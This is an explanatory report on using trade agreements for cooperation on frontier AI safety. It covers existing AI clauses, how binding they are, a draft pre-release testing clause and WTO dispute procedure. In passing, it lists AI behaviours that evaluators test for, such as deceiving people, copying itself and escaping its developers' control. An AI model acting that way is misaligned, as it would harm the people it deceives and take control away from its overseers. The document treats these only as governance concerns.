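# Can trade agreements serve as a venue for AI safety cooperation?

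## Why look to trade agreements for AI safety cooperation?

A trade agreement is a treaty in which governments make commitments to each other on tariffs (taxes on imports), market access and related rules. It may link two countries or a whole region. The widest agreements are those of the World Trade Organization (WTO), where most of the world's governments negotiate trade rules and bring disputes about them. Since 2020, some governments have also signed digital economy agreements, which cover only digital matters such as data flows, electronic payments and artificial intelligence (AI).

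Governments have so far discussed the dangers of the most capable AI systems mostly at summits, in a network of testing institutes and at the United Nations. Most of what they agree there is voluntary. Trade agreements, by contrast, create legal duties, a procedure for complaints and a penalty for governments that lose a complaint and do not comply. Since 2023, several trade specialists have argued that governments should use trade agreements for AI as well.

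### How a trade agreement binds governments

At its core, a trade agreement is a bargain in which each government gives something up (a "concession") to get something it wants. One government might lower its tariff on cars, for example, while the other opens its market to foreign insurers. If one side breaks the agreement, the other can take back its concession. No police force can make a government lower a tariff, so trade law relies mostly on this threat for enforcement.

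How strongly a trade agreement binds a government depends on the wording of each clause. A binding, or "hard", commitment uses words such as "shall ensure", and a government can breach it. A best-endeavours, or "soft", clause ("shall endeavour to") asks a government only to try, cooperate or recognise something. A government that tries and fails has still complied, and it is hard to prove that a government barely tried. *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, by Sisto and van der Marel, examines whether soft AI provisions increase trade in AI-intensive sectors even without an enforceable duty. Even a clear increase would not show whether these provisions make anyone safer.

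Most trade agreements also forbid discrimination. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a WTO member must give every other member the best treatment it gives any one of them, although WTO law lets smaller groups depart from this when they cut barriers among themselves. Under the national treatment rule, a government may not treat foreign products worse than its own once they are on the market. For services, national treatment covers only the sectors a government has opened. A country that tested foreign AI models before release but not its own would invite a complaint, and a test that applied equally to every model would be much easier to defend.

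Trade agreements also contain exceptions, which let a government set aside its trade duties for certain purposes. In *Toward international cooperation on foundational AI models*, a Brookings Institution report, Meltzer (2023) compares two kinds that appear in rules on cross-border data. CPTPP, a trans-Pacific agreement, follows the WTO's general exception for services, which requires a government to show that its measure serves a listed aim, such as protecting health or privacy, and is not disguised protectionism. RCEP, an Asian agreement that includes China, follows the WTO's security exception, which leaves far more to the government's own judgement.

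Two WTO agreements reach further into domestic regulation, and proponents of the trade channel borrow from both. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their product rules on international standards or justify departing from them. It covers only goods, as Meltzer points out, while much AI is delivered as a cloud service. The Sanitary and Phytosanitary Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, requires governments to base their measures on a risk assessment but lets them decide how much risk to accept.

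Committees keep trade agreements running between negotiations. WTO members notify one another of draft product rules and comment on them in committee, often before the rules take effect. Many bilateral agreements set up a joint committee that meets regularly and can update technical annexes.

When talks fail, governments can turn to dispute settlement, in which one government complains that another broke the agreement and a panel rules on the complaint. If the loser does not comply, the winner may withdraw trade benefits, for instance by raising tariffs on the loser's exports. Trade lawyers call this "suspension of concessions".

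### What AI safety cooperation involves

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risk is the risk that such models contribute to very large-scale harm, for example through AI-aided biological or cyber attacks or loss of human control over AI systems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that experts disagree about how likely or how near a loss of control is. Some think it could end in the "marginalization or extinction of humanity".

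Most AI regulation addresses other serious harms, such as biased hiring software, leaked personal data and false news stories. Trade texts and the articles about them often use "safe AI" when discussing these harms. But a rule that handles them well may do nothing about a model that helps someone build a weapon.

AI safety cooperation, meaning joint work by governments to reduce catastrophic risk from frontier AI, involves five tasks.

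1. Shared risk thresholds. Governments need a common line above which special rules apply. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed draw it in training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. The treaty proposals start lower, at anything from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, which is a ten-thousandfold spread. Any such line also ages, because better algorithms get the same capability out of less compute. One proposal has governments review the number every year. Other researchers would revise it every couple of months.

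2. Testing before release. Evaluators check whether a model can, for instance, carry out cyber attacks, deceive people, help acquire weapons or copy itself. The science behind these tests is young. Small changes to a prompt can shift the results considerably, and nobody can foresee every dangerous use. The UK's AI institute warned in 2024 that evaluations could not yet serve to certify a system as safe. This matters for trade agreements, which often work by having one country accept another's certificates.

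3. Incident alerts. Governments and developers tell each other quickly when a model causes serious harm, escapes its controls or nearly does.

4. Verification. Each government needs some way to check that the others are keeping their promises. Scholefield and colleagues expect this to require international cooperation, since the supply chain for AI hardware crosses many borders. Chips are physical objects from a small number of suppliers, which makes them easier to track than software.

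5. Agreed limits or halts. Some proposals would let only a joint international laboratory develop models above a second, higher threshold. A few add a third threshold and ban everything beyond it. One draft treaty puts that ban at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Scholefield and colleagues themselves propose a treaty under which a network of national institutes could pause development that poses unacceptable risks.

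The tasks depend on one another, because a halt is worth little if nobody can check it. On 16 September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses will not solve the problem if they are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

### Where governments cooperate now

Government testing bodies do the most technical work. By early 2025 the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies. Their network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, helps members compare testing methods. It is not based on a treaty, and it cannot stop a release or order a developer to hand over a model.

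In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It has the legal form that the other forums lack, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than AI safety. It sets no threshold for dangerous models and lets governments exclude national security activities. Governments settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, without the panels or penalties found in trade agreements.

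The summit series has had the opposite problem. It began in the UK in November 2023, when 28 countries and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. They included both the US and China, which is still rare. At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies made the Frontier Safety Commitments. But these commitments are voluntary, and each host country sets a new agenda.

On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It comes closer to the five tasks than most earlier declarations. The Dutch government's copy of the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), contains a commitment to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and names cyber attacks, mass-casualty weapons and loss of control. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive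 findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training. The language on incidents is softer, with signatories recognising the value of sharing timely information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared risk limits, and the French AI safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth. The list of signatories is a bigger weakness. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. Neither did the US or China, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. The US government has leaned towards a domestic approach. In September, President Donald Trump gathered top executives, who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according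 to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

Published copies of the Paris Call differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, while the Dutch copy lists nine of each. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements, which would explain the three extra governments but not why one company, Sakana AI, is missing from the Dutch list. More importantly, the Dutch copy and the French presidency's own, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the areas that need urgent results, while the Canadian copy omits the word. This difference hardly matters in a political declaration, but trade negotiators would have to resolve it before signing because a dispute panel may one day have to interpret the text.

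The broadest forum is the UN, which has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every country and an independent scientific panel. On 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that cooperation should include common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and matching safeguards. These proposals cover much of the list above, but the Secretary-General can only urge states to adopt them.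 Member states would have to negotiate the framework, decide whether it binds them and agree on who provides the oversight.

### The case for the trade channel

In *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, Kushe and Mugdha (2025) observe that the AI principles of bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO have no means of enforcement, no dispute settlement and no agreed definition of a high-risk system. They consider a global AI treaty unlikely because the US, the EU and China have such different ideas about regulation. Two governments, or a handful, can still reach agreements, so the paper argues that countries should use free trade agreements to try out enforceable AI rules, one deal at a time. A wider framework could grow out of the results.

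Anukoonwattaka, Duval and Sutthivana (2025), officials and consultants at ESCAP, the UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, call the WTO the logical forum but a slow one, which is why countries turn to smaller agreements. Their article, *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements*, also appeared with Sutthivana as first author under the title *How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety*. Meltzer had already doubted in 2023 that the WTO could build the cooperation that AI needs, given the rivalry between the major powers.

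Meltzer also proposes a division of labour in which faster-moving forums, such as technical standards bodies and the G7 group of rich democracies, work out what good practice looks like, and trade agreements then turn the results into commitments. For example, governments could write the G7's code of conduct for AI developers into a trade agreement, or promise to base their AI rules on international standards, for services as well as goods. This is probably the most useful idea in the early literature, because it does not require trade negotiators to become experts on dangerous AI capabilities, though it does require other forums to work out good practice first.

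Proponents also expect weak clauses to grow stronger. Kushe and Mugdha accept that best-endeavours language often reflects a lack of precedent or consensus, and they liken today's AI clauses to the first mentions of e-commerce in trade agreements. They want each clause to include a timetable for becoming binding. A standing Committee on AI and Digital Trust would update the technical annexes, interpret the text and carry out joint audits where necessary. The updates would, at least on paper, address the concern that a treaty would lock in a threshold or definition that soon goes out of date.

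Some evidence suggests that trade ties help governments work together on AI. OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* attributes the strength of South-East Asian cooperation on AI-related issues to the region's digital trade provisions. But those issues are data flows and AI adoption, where countries usually gain from cooperating, whereas a limit on frontier development would require them to give something up.

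Kushe and Mugdha overstate their case by calling free trade agreements the only viable mechanism for harmonising AI regulation, because the Council of Europe convention shows that governments can conclude an AI treaty outside trade. Their claim that no existing forum combines binding rules, broad membership and a way to settle disputes is more convincing. Nothing agreed in Paris or proposed in Barbados has changed that.

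Very little of this directly concerns catastrophic risk. The ESCAP article has "AI safety" in one of its titles, but it is mainly about ethical AI, transparent algorithms, compatible rules and economic growth, and it acknowledges that existing AI provisions are limited in scope and enforceability. Meltzer's list of risks includes discrimination, misinformation and copyright, and the closest it comes to catastrophe is the worry that a chatbot might explain how to build a bomb. Meltzer expressly sets aside national security uses of AI, the related cyber risks, and the alignment of superhuman AI with human goals, and doubts that trade agreements are well suited to addressing them.

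The table sorts the main proposals by what they are chiefly for and by the safety task they come closest to.

| Proposal | Proponent | Chief purpose | Nearest safety task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify partners of AI safety incidents and model failures that may cross borders | Kushe and Mugdha | Safety in general, which would include catastrophic risk | Incident alerts |
| Joint audits and shared access to audit logs | Kushe and Mugdha | Accountability of high-risk AI | Testing, verification |
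| Mutual recognition of AI audits and conformity tests | Meltzer | Lower costs for exporters | Testing |
| Duty to base AI rules on a risk assessment | Meltzer | Preventing needless trade barriers | Thresholds, though each government keeps its own |
| Internationally aligned frameworks for ethical AI | Sutthivana and colleagues | Ethics, trust, growth | None directly |
| Easier access to chips and computing power | Meltzer; Kushe and Mugdha | Growth, wider access to AI | None |

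A duty to notify other countries of incidents fits trade agreements best, because it resembles what trade committees already do with draft regulations. It would be useful even between two countries. Joint audits could also help if the auditors look for dangerous capabilities and have access to the models themselves. Mutual recognition is more doubtful. If country A must accept country B's certificate, A's protection is only as good as B's test, and the tests are not yet reliable enough for that.

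None of these proponents offers a clause that would limit or halt the development of a frontier model, and the proposals on computing power could make such a limit harder to enforce. Kushe and Mugdha want trade partners to give each other predictable, affordable and non-discriminatory access to computing resources, and to announce most new restrictions on chip exports in advance. That is a reasonable request from countries that fear being shut out of AI, but a government would have to count, and perhaps withhold, the same chips to enforce an agreed limit.

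## What do AI clauses in trade agreements commit governments to?

Most AI clauses in trade agreements commit governments to recognise that AI is important, to try to promote good rules for it, and to cooperate on research and business. Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, compared the five agreements in which they found AI-specific provisions. The provisions are short, at 150 to 350 words each, and none of the agreements defines AI. The comparison leaves out the UK–Australia agreement, which Anukoonwattaka and colleagues at ESCAP count as having a dedicated AI provision.

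### The clauses in order of date

| Agreement and year of signature | Words that carry the duty | Subject | Does dispute settlement apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China–Mauritius (2019) | "agree to cooperate" | Exchanges of teachers, researchers and students | No |
| DEPA: Chile, New Zealand, Singapore (2020) | "shall endeavour to promote" | Ethical and governance frameworks | Yes |
| Australia–Singapore (2020) | "collaborate and promote" | Ethical frameworks, research, commerce | Li and Tanita find no robust enforcement |
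| UK–Australia (2021) | Recognise, promote, cooperate | Governance frameworks, research, commerce | Anukoonwattaka and colleagues call enforceability limited across AI-related agreements |
| UK–Singapore (2022) | Take part, cooperate | Governance frameworks, interoperability, research, investment | As for Australia–Singapore |
| UK–New Zealand (2022) | Take part, cooperate | Emerging technologies, interoperability, bias | As for Australia–Singapore |
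| Korea–Singapore (2022) | "collaborate and promote" | Ethical frameworks, exchange of information | As for Australia–Singapore |
| EU–Singapore (2025) | "affirm" | Leaves AI to a separate partnership | Yes |

The first agreement to mention AI did so in an article on education. In Invest Mauritius' *FTA between the Republic of Mauritius and the People's Republic of China* (2022), the two governments agree to exchange staff and students in programmes of mutual benefit, and AI is the last example listed. The chapter containing this article is exempt from dispute settlement, so neither government could bring a case if the exchanges never took place.

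Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in June 2020, and its AI article became the reference point for later ones. Article 8.2 has four paragraphs in the official *Text of the DEPA*, published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. In the first two, members recognise that AI use is spreading and that ethical and governance frameworks are important, and they acknowledge the benefit of aligning these frameworks internationally so that people can use AI across borders. Only the last two call for action. Members "shall endeavour to promote" the adoption of such frameworks and, when adopting them, to consider international principles such as explainability, transparency, fairness and human-centred values.

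DEPA is much firmer about spam than about AI. Each member "shall adopt or maintain measures" against unsolicited commercial messages and must give people recourse against senders who break the rules. Members also "shall promote" cooperation on financial technology, whereas the next article, on AI, commits them only to "endeavour".

Surprisingly, one DEPA member could take another to arbitration over the AI article. DEPA allows arbitration over every article except four, which deal with discrimination against digital products, products that use cryptography, cross-border data transfers and the location of computing facilities. The members excluded some of the most commercially valuable clauses but not the AI article, presumably because a government is unlikely to lose a case over a duty to "endeavour". Any member may also ask another in writing about a matter within the scope of the dispute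 rules, and the other must normally respond within 20 days. A government could use this to find out what a partner has done about "safe" AI.

Korea joined DEPA in May 2024 and Costa Rica in September 2026, according to *Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA)* by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. Eight more economies have applied, including China and Canada.

Australia and Singapore went further than DEPA on cooperation. According to Li and Tanita, their agreement encourages the two governments to exchange information on AI, look for commercial opportunities, and bring researchers and businesses together. Korea and Singapore then copied the opening paragraph word for word in their own agreement. One general aim of the *Korea-Singapore Digital Partnership Agreement* (Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry) is to "leverage emerging technologies to deepen the Parties' economic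 relationship", which fairly describes the purpose of most of these clauses.

The UK's agreements contain the most detail. UK–Singapore encourages the two governments to share information on AI research, laws, enforcement and compliance, and to work together on deployment, "test-bedding" and investment. Test-bedding means trying out new products in realistic conditions, not testing models for dangerous capabilities. UK–New Zealand treats AI as one of several emerging technologies. It refers to the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that work on AI policy, and raises the problem of unintended bias. According to the ESCAP officials, UK–Australia also refers to existing international AI principles.

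Li and Tanita treat "shall cooperate" as encouragement, much like "shall endeavour". TAPED, a University of Lucerne database of digital trade clauses, classifies such wording similarly. Sisto and van der Marel explain that the database counts a cooperation clause as binding only if the treaty obliges governments to cooperate in certain areas within a set framework and timeframe. None of the AI clauses that Li and Tanita describe seems to meet that standard. A government might still breach a duty to cooperate if it refused every meeting, but attending a yearly seminar would be enough to comply.

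A clause can be open to arbitration and still give a panel almost nothing to enforce, as DEPA shows. It therefore matters less that Li and Tanita do not examine the dispute chapters of the four bilateral agreements individually.

### Do any of the clauses mention catastrophic risk?

None of the seven agreements from before 2024 appears to have an AI clause that mentions catastrophic risk. The treaty texts confirm this for China–Mauritius and DEPA. For the three other Singapore agreements and UK–New Zealand, the evidence is Li and Tanita's comparison, which sorts the clauses' contents under headings such as economic benefits, ethical frameworks, risk-based approaches and commercialisation. No heading concerns weapons, large-scale attacks or loss of control. The evidence for UK–Australia is weaker because it comes from the ESCAP officials' summary of the dedicated AI provisions as a group.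 Their article does not list every agreement it counts, so the claim is unproven for the unlisted ones. Those agreements are unlikely to mention catastrophic risk, because several of them mention AI only within a broader cooperation framework.

The closest wording to a safety commitment is DEPA's phrase "trusted, safe and responsible use of AI technologies", and most later agreements use similar wording. DEPA does not define "safe". The principles that follow the phrase concern fairness and transparency, and the stated purpose of aligning AI frameworks is to make AI easier to adopt and use across member countries. The word "use" also narrows the clause, because its ordinary meaning would not cover a model that escapes its developer's control during training, before anyone has bought or used it.

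The vague wording leaves governments some room to address AI safety. DEPA's members could read "safe" to include protection against AI-aided biological attacks, and they could start joint work on testing without amending the agreement, because DEPA lets them set out the details of cooperation in separate memoranda. The UK's agreements with Singapore and New Zealand both mention a risk-based approach, meaning stricter rules for riskier systems, so a government could place frontier models in its own highest risk category. But nothing in Li and Tanita's account suggests that the parties agreed on a common scale of risk.

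Governments often move their AI cooperation into side documents. The Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's page *Australia and Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* lists AI among the subjects the two countries handle through memoranda of understanding. A later memorandum comes closer to addressing safety than the treaty does. In the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on cooperation on artificial intelligence between Australia and Singapore*, the two governments want to realise the benefits of AI and "minimise any risks", which, as worded, must include catastrophic ones. But they call themselves "participants" that have reached "understandings", terms diplomats usually use when they do not intend to create legal duties. Similarly, the UK government's *UK-Singapore Digital Economy Agreement* (2023) provides that the parties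 "may" cooperate through memoranda and joint projects.

### Has the wording changed since 2024?

A newer digital trade agreement between the EU and Singapore, now in force, comes no closer to covering catastrophic risk. *Agreement on digital trade* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) mentions AI twice. In Article 14, the two sides "affirm" a separate Digital Partnership, signed in 2023, as the main framework for cooperation on AI and other digital topics. This is weaker than DEPA because it doesn't ask the two sides even to attempt anything. Dispute settlement covers the whole agreement, but an affirmation creates no obligation that a panel could find breached.

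The other mention is in a footnote. The agreement forbids most restrictions on cross-border data transfers but makes an exception for legitimate policy objectives, and the footnote lists "safe and trustworthy artificial intelligence" as one of them. The footnote gives governments grounds to restrict data transfers for AI safety but does not require them to. The same list of objectives also applies to the exceptions to the agreement's source-code clause.

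Two other provisions come closer to AI safety cooperation, although neither mentions AI. Under the cybersecurity article, the two sides should try to deal with incidents promptly and share information about them. The second paragraph of Article 14 binds them to exchange information on the regulation of spam, consumer protection, copyright and "any other matters relevant for the development of digital trade". Either side could argue that this last category includes rules on testing AI models, but the duty covers information about regulations and would not clearly extend to test results.

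Other agreements may go further than this one. The ESCAP count stops too early to show whether that is true of the EU's agreements with Korea and India, the UK–India agreement, the ASEAN digital framework or the newest agreements of the United Arab Emirates. The ESCAP officials do mention the Emirates' agreement with Cambodia, and they describe its AI provision as being at an early stage.

Proposals for future clauses keep to the same subjects. The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC, 2025) published a proposal to add AI governance principles to the e-commerce rules of the CPTPP. It covers algorithmic transparency, ethical AI and risk-based regulation, and suggests considering alignment with the Council of Europe's AI convention. Japan is leading a project at APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, to develop ideas for AI provisions in future trade agreements. The project, due to end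 in March 2027, is about provisions on AI adoption, although having both the US and China as co-sponsors makes it an unusual place for a safety clause to start.

### What the studies count

By January 2025, the ESCAP officials had found 16 trade agreements worldwide that mention AI, about 2.5% of all trade agreements. Fourteen of them came from Asia-Pacific economies. Nine of those 14 have a provision specifically about AI, and the other five mention it in passing, as China–Mauritius does. Six of the nine encourage international alignment without naming a framework to align with, so governments can follow quite different principles and still comply. This simple count mainly shows how rare the clauses are and how few governments write them.

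Two similar figures are easy to confuse with the number of agreements that have AI clauses. Scoop's *Trade Momentum Slows As The Asia-Pacific Region Adjusts To Shifting Global Conditions* reports a newer ESCAP count of 16 digital trade agreements worldwide, 12 of them with Asia-Pacific members, but that count includes agreements without an AI clause. *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space* (Khorana and Mahate, 2026) also covers 16 agreements, but a different set.

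The economists Khorana and Mahate scored the depth of AI-relevant rules in 16 trade agreements that bind 50 countries. They covered five areas: data privacy, cross-border data flows, open government data, the location of computing facilities, and domestic data infrastructure. In each area, an agreement can earn up to five points each for structure (a footnote earns one, a whole chapter five), location in the treaty, and strength of commitment, for a maximum total of 75. The average agreement scores 30, or 40%, and the median is 40. All 16 have rules on cross-border data flows, while only four deal with open government data and one with domestic data infrastructure. They conclude that governments are quicker to put these subjects into treaties than to make the rules binding, and that a small group of countries writes templates that the others adopt.

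The finding about templates suggests that one well-placed safety clause could spread to other agreements. Model texts might be a good place to introduce one. For example, governments can adapt the Digital Cooperation Organization's *Model Digital Economy Agreement with Commentary* (2026) to their own needs.

The index scores reveal very little about AI clauses. The CPTPP has no AI clause, yet it scores 40, exactly the median, from 12 points for privacy, 14 for data flows and 14 for the location of computing facilities. DEPA has a dedicated AI article but scores 30. Even that is slightly too high, because the index counts DEPA's open-data clause as a full obligation, although the treaty only has members "endeavour" to publish open data, which is worth four points on the index's scale. A high score mostly reflects binding rules that keep data moving, and these can leave a government with less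 freedom to regulate AI.

Sisto and van der Marel, in a study for the think tank ECIPE, asked whether soft clauses have any effect. They used 537 "AI-related" provisions from 137 agreements in the TAPED database, 60% of them binding. They identified the sectors that depend most on AI from a European survey of the share of firms in each sector with at least one AI technology. They fitted a gravity model, the standard statistical tool for explaining how much countries trade with each other. Its controls account for lasting differences between pairs of countries, trends within each pair, and anything that changes a country's total imports or exports in a given year.

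One study associates deeper binding provisions with about 13% more trade in AI-intensive sectors, and deeper non-binding provisions with about 12% more. Binding provisions seem to work best for customs duties and data protection. Non-binding provisions are especially effective for data flows and newer subjects such as standards and interoperability, where, according to the study, cooperation matters but is hard to enforce by law.

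This is the best evidence so far that a best-endeavours clause can have economic effects, but it measures trade rather than safety. The 537 provisions include ones on duty-free electronic transmissions, trade secrets and source code, so a clause that makes it harder to inspect a model could count towards "AI-related depth". Exporters also have their own reasons to follow a common technical standard once two governments agree on it, since it saves them money, whereas a developer that has to delay a profitable release for testing has no such incentive. A study of safety would need a different measure, such as the number of frontier models independently tested before and after a clause took effect.

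### Turning a cooperation clause into a duty to test

DEPA's Article 8.2 is a good starting point for a binding safety clause because dispute settlement already covers it. The dispute rules could stay the same, but nearly everything in the article's operative sentence would have to change.

| DEPA's wording | Replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "the Parties" | "each Party" | Every government answers for its own conduct |
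| "shall endeavour to promote" | "shall ensure" | A panel asks whether the test happened, rather than whether the government tried |
| "ethical and governance frameworks" | a test by a competent body before release | The duty concerns an act that someone can check |
| "trusted, safe and responsible use" | dangerous capabilities in an annex | The clause addresses what the model can do |
| "AI technologies" | "covered model", with a threshold | The duty applies to frontier AI and leaves ordinary software alone |

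Changing the verb alone would achieve little. If members had to "ensure" the adoption of ethical frameworks, a government could comply by publishing a voluntary guideline. Changing only the subject would not work either, because the duty would still be only to try. A full version might read:

1. Each Party shall ensure that a competent body tests every covered model for the dangerous capabilities in Annex A before anyone makes that model available in its territory.
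2. "Covered model" means a general-purpose AI model that a developer trained with more computing operations than the number in Annex B.
3. Each Party shall give its competent body the legal power to obtain the access that the tests require.
4. Each Party shall send the results to the other Parties within 30 days of each test.
5. The Joint Committee shall review both annexes every year and may amend them by a two-thirds majority.

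Paragraph 5 provides for a majority vote because DEPA's Joint Committee normally decides by consensus, which would let a single member block a stricter threshold or a new entry on the list of dangerous capabilities.

Governments that find "shall ensure" too strong could borrow a middle option from the EU–Singapore agreement. Its consumer protection article requires each side to adopt or maintain measures that "aim to ensure" the safety of goods during normal or reasonably foreseeable use. This shows that governments will accept a binding duty on product safety in a digital trade agreement. But a panel could check only that the measures exist and have the right aim. The article also covers only goods, so it would not apply to a model that a company offers as an online service.

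A confidentiality exception could undo paragraph 4. Under Article 37 of the EU–Singapore agreement, neither side has to hand over confidential information if doing so would harm the public interest or a company's legitimate commercial interests. Results that show how a model could help someone build a weapon would easily qualify for this exception, and many other results might too. A safety clause in an agreement with such an article would have to override it and specify who may see the results.

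Even the full version has gaps. It requires a test but does not forbid a release after a bad result. Closing that gap would require the parties to agree on what counts as failing, which is much harder than agreeing to test. The duty also starts only when someone makes the model available, so a developer could run a dangerous model internally for months without triggering it. Governments could move the trigger to the start of training or to first internal use, but they would then be regulating what happens inside a laboratory rather than what enters their market, which is far from what trade agreements usually cover.

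## Could trade dispute settlement enforce an AI safety commitment?

The draft clause above would require governments to test frontier models before release. If a government ignored it, its partners could bring a case, as they can over tariffs. The WTO has the most detailed procedure for such cases, and many other trade agreements copy parts of it. But a WTO case usually takes years, the penalty depends on how much trade was lost rather than how dangerous the violation was, and the accused government can defend itself on national security grounds. Drafters could fix some of these problems, but only if the governments they want to bind agree.

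### The steps of a WTO dispute

Only governments can bring a WTO dispute, and they must start with consultations. Under the *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, a government that receives a complaint must reply within 10 days and begin talks within 30. If the talks have not settled the matter after 60 days, the complainant can ask for a panel.

The request for a panel goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, in which all WTO members sit. The accused government can block it once, but at the next meeting the panel goes ahead unless every member present, including the complainant, agrees to drop the case. On 24 November 2026 the US objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on new US tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The US cannot block a second request on its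 own.

A panel normally has three members, most of them trade diplomats or trade lawyers. If the two governments cannot agree on the members within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them. The panel reads written arguments, usually meets both sides twice and shows them a draft before it issues its final report. If it finds a breach, it recommends that the offending government comply with the agreement, but it does not award damages for past harm.

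The members then adopt the report, which makes it binding, unless they all agree not to or one side appeals. An appeal can deal only with points of law. If the losing government cannot comply immediately, it gets a "reasonable period" to do so. If it has not complied when that period ends, and the two sides do not agree on compensation within the next 20 days, the winner can ask for permission to suspend concessions. Arbitrators settle any dispute over how much the winner can suspend.

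| Stage | Normal limit | Urgent cases | Practice up to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days | 20 days | – |
| Panel, from its establishment to the published report | 9 months | Panel aims to report 3 months after its appointment | 12 to 37 months |
| Appeal | 60 days, at most 90 | As fast as possible | 117 to 170 days |
| Period for compliance | Guideline of 15 months at most | No separate limit | 11.5 months on average, where an arbitrator set it |
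| Arbitration over the amount of retaliation | 60 days after the compliance period ends | No separate limit | – |

The figures for practice come from *Trade Justice Delayed Is Trade Justice Denied* (Bacchus and Lester, 2019), which covers the ten latest panel reports and ten appeals from 2015 onwards. The WTO's first ten panels took only 226 to 455 days. Possible reasons for the slowdown include more claims per case, a larger body of past rulings and a bigger role for private lawyers. Korea's complaint about US duties on washing machines took more than four years to reach the end of the compliance period. A government can keep breaking the rules in the meantime, which Bacchus and Lester call a "free pass".

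### Appeals into the void

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. It should have seven members, and each case requires three. WTO members appoint them by consensus, so one government can block an appointment. The US did so repeatedly until fewer than three members were left. The US argues that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that governments never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. In November 2026, Colombia, on behalf of 132 WTO members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, and the US refused again. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years.

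A government that loses a dispute can block the panel's ruling by appealing it. Members cannot adopt the panel's report until the appeal is complete, and the appeal cannot be completed while the appeals bench is empty. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void".

Some governments have agreed to close this escape route among themselves. Their Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), set up in 2020, replaces only the appeal stage. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, hear each appeal, and the governments promise to accept the award. Arbitrators had issued a first award by the time *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023) described how the arrangement works.

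Cambodia joined the MPIA in September 2026, bringing it to 62 WTO members and 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China, the EU and its member states, the UK, Japan and Canada belong, but the US does not. India and Korea are also missing from the list in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026), which is complete except for Cambodia. The UK could therefore get a binding ruling against China, but not against the US if the US chose to appeal. Since many leading AI developers are American, the gap is larger for AI than the share of world trade suggests. WTO members have begun to discuss making panel reports final, which would close the gap.

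A WTO panel could hear a case about the draft clause only if members added the clause to the WTO's own agreements. If the clause were in a bilateral or digital economy agreement, a panel under that agreement would hear the case. Unlike at the WTO, the two governments usually pick the panellists for each case, there is normally no appeal, and there is seldom a permanent staff of trade lawyers to help. The lack of an appeal is an advantage, because the loser can't block a ruling by appealing to a body with no members, as it can at the WTO. But a government can stall the case by never naming its panellist, unless the agreement provides another way to fill the seat.

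### A worked example: the missing test

Suppose states A and B have signed the draft clause and apply the WTO's procedure and time limits to it, without an appeal stage. A company in B then puts a frontier model online, and A believes nobody tested it.

A has to prove that the model exceeded the computing threshold and that someone made it available in B before any competent body had tested it for the listed dangerous capabilities. A does not have to prove that the model is dangerous. It also does not have to show that B's government wanted the release, because "shall ensure" makes B answerable for the result. Under WTO rules, proof of the breach creates a presumption that it harmed A, which B has to rebut.

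The release date is public, but the amount of computing may not be, in which case A would have to rely on outside estimates based on the developer's chips and the length of the training run. The missing test is harder to prove, since A has to show that something did not happen. Paragraph 4 of the draft clause helps because it required B to send its partners the results within 30 days. If B sent nothing, A can cite that as evidence. If B replies that a test took place but the results are secret, A has little other evidence to use.

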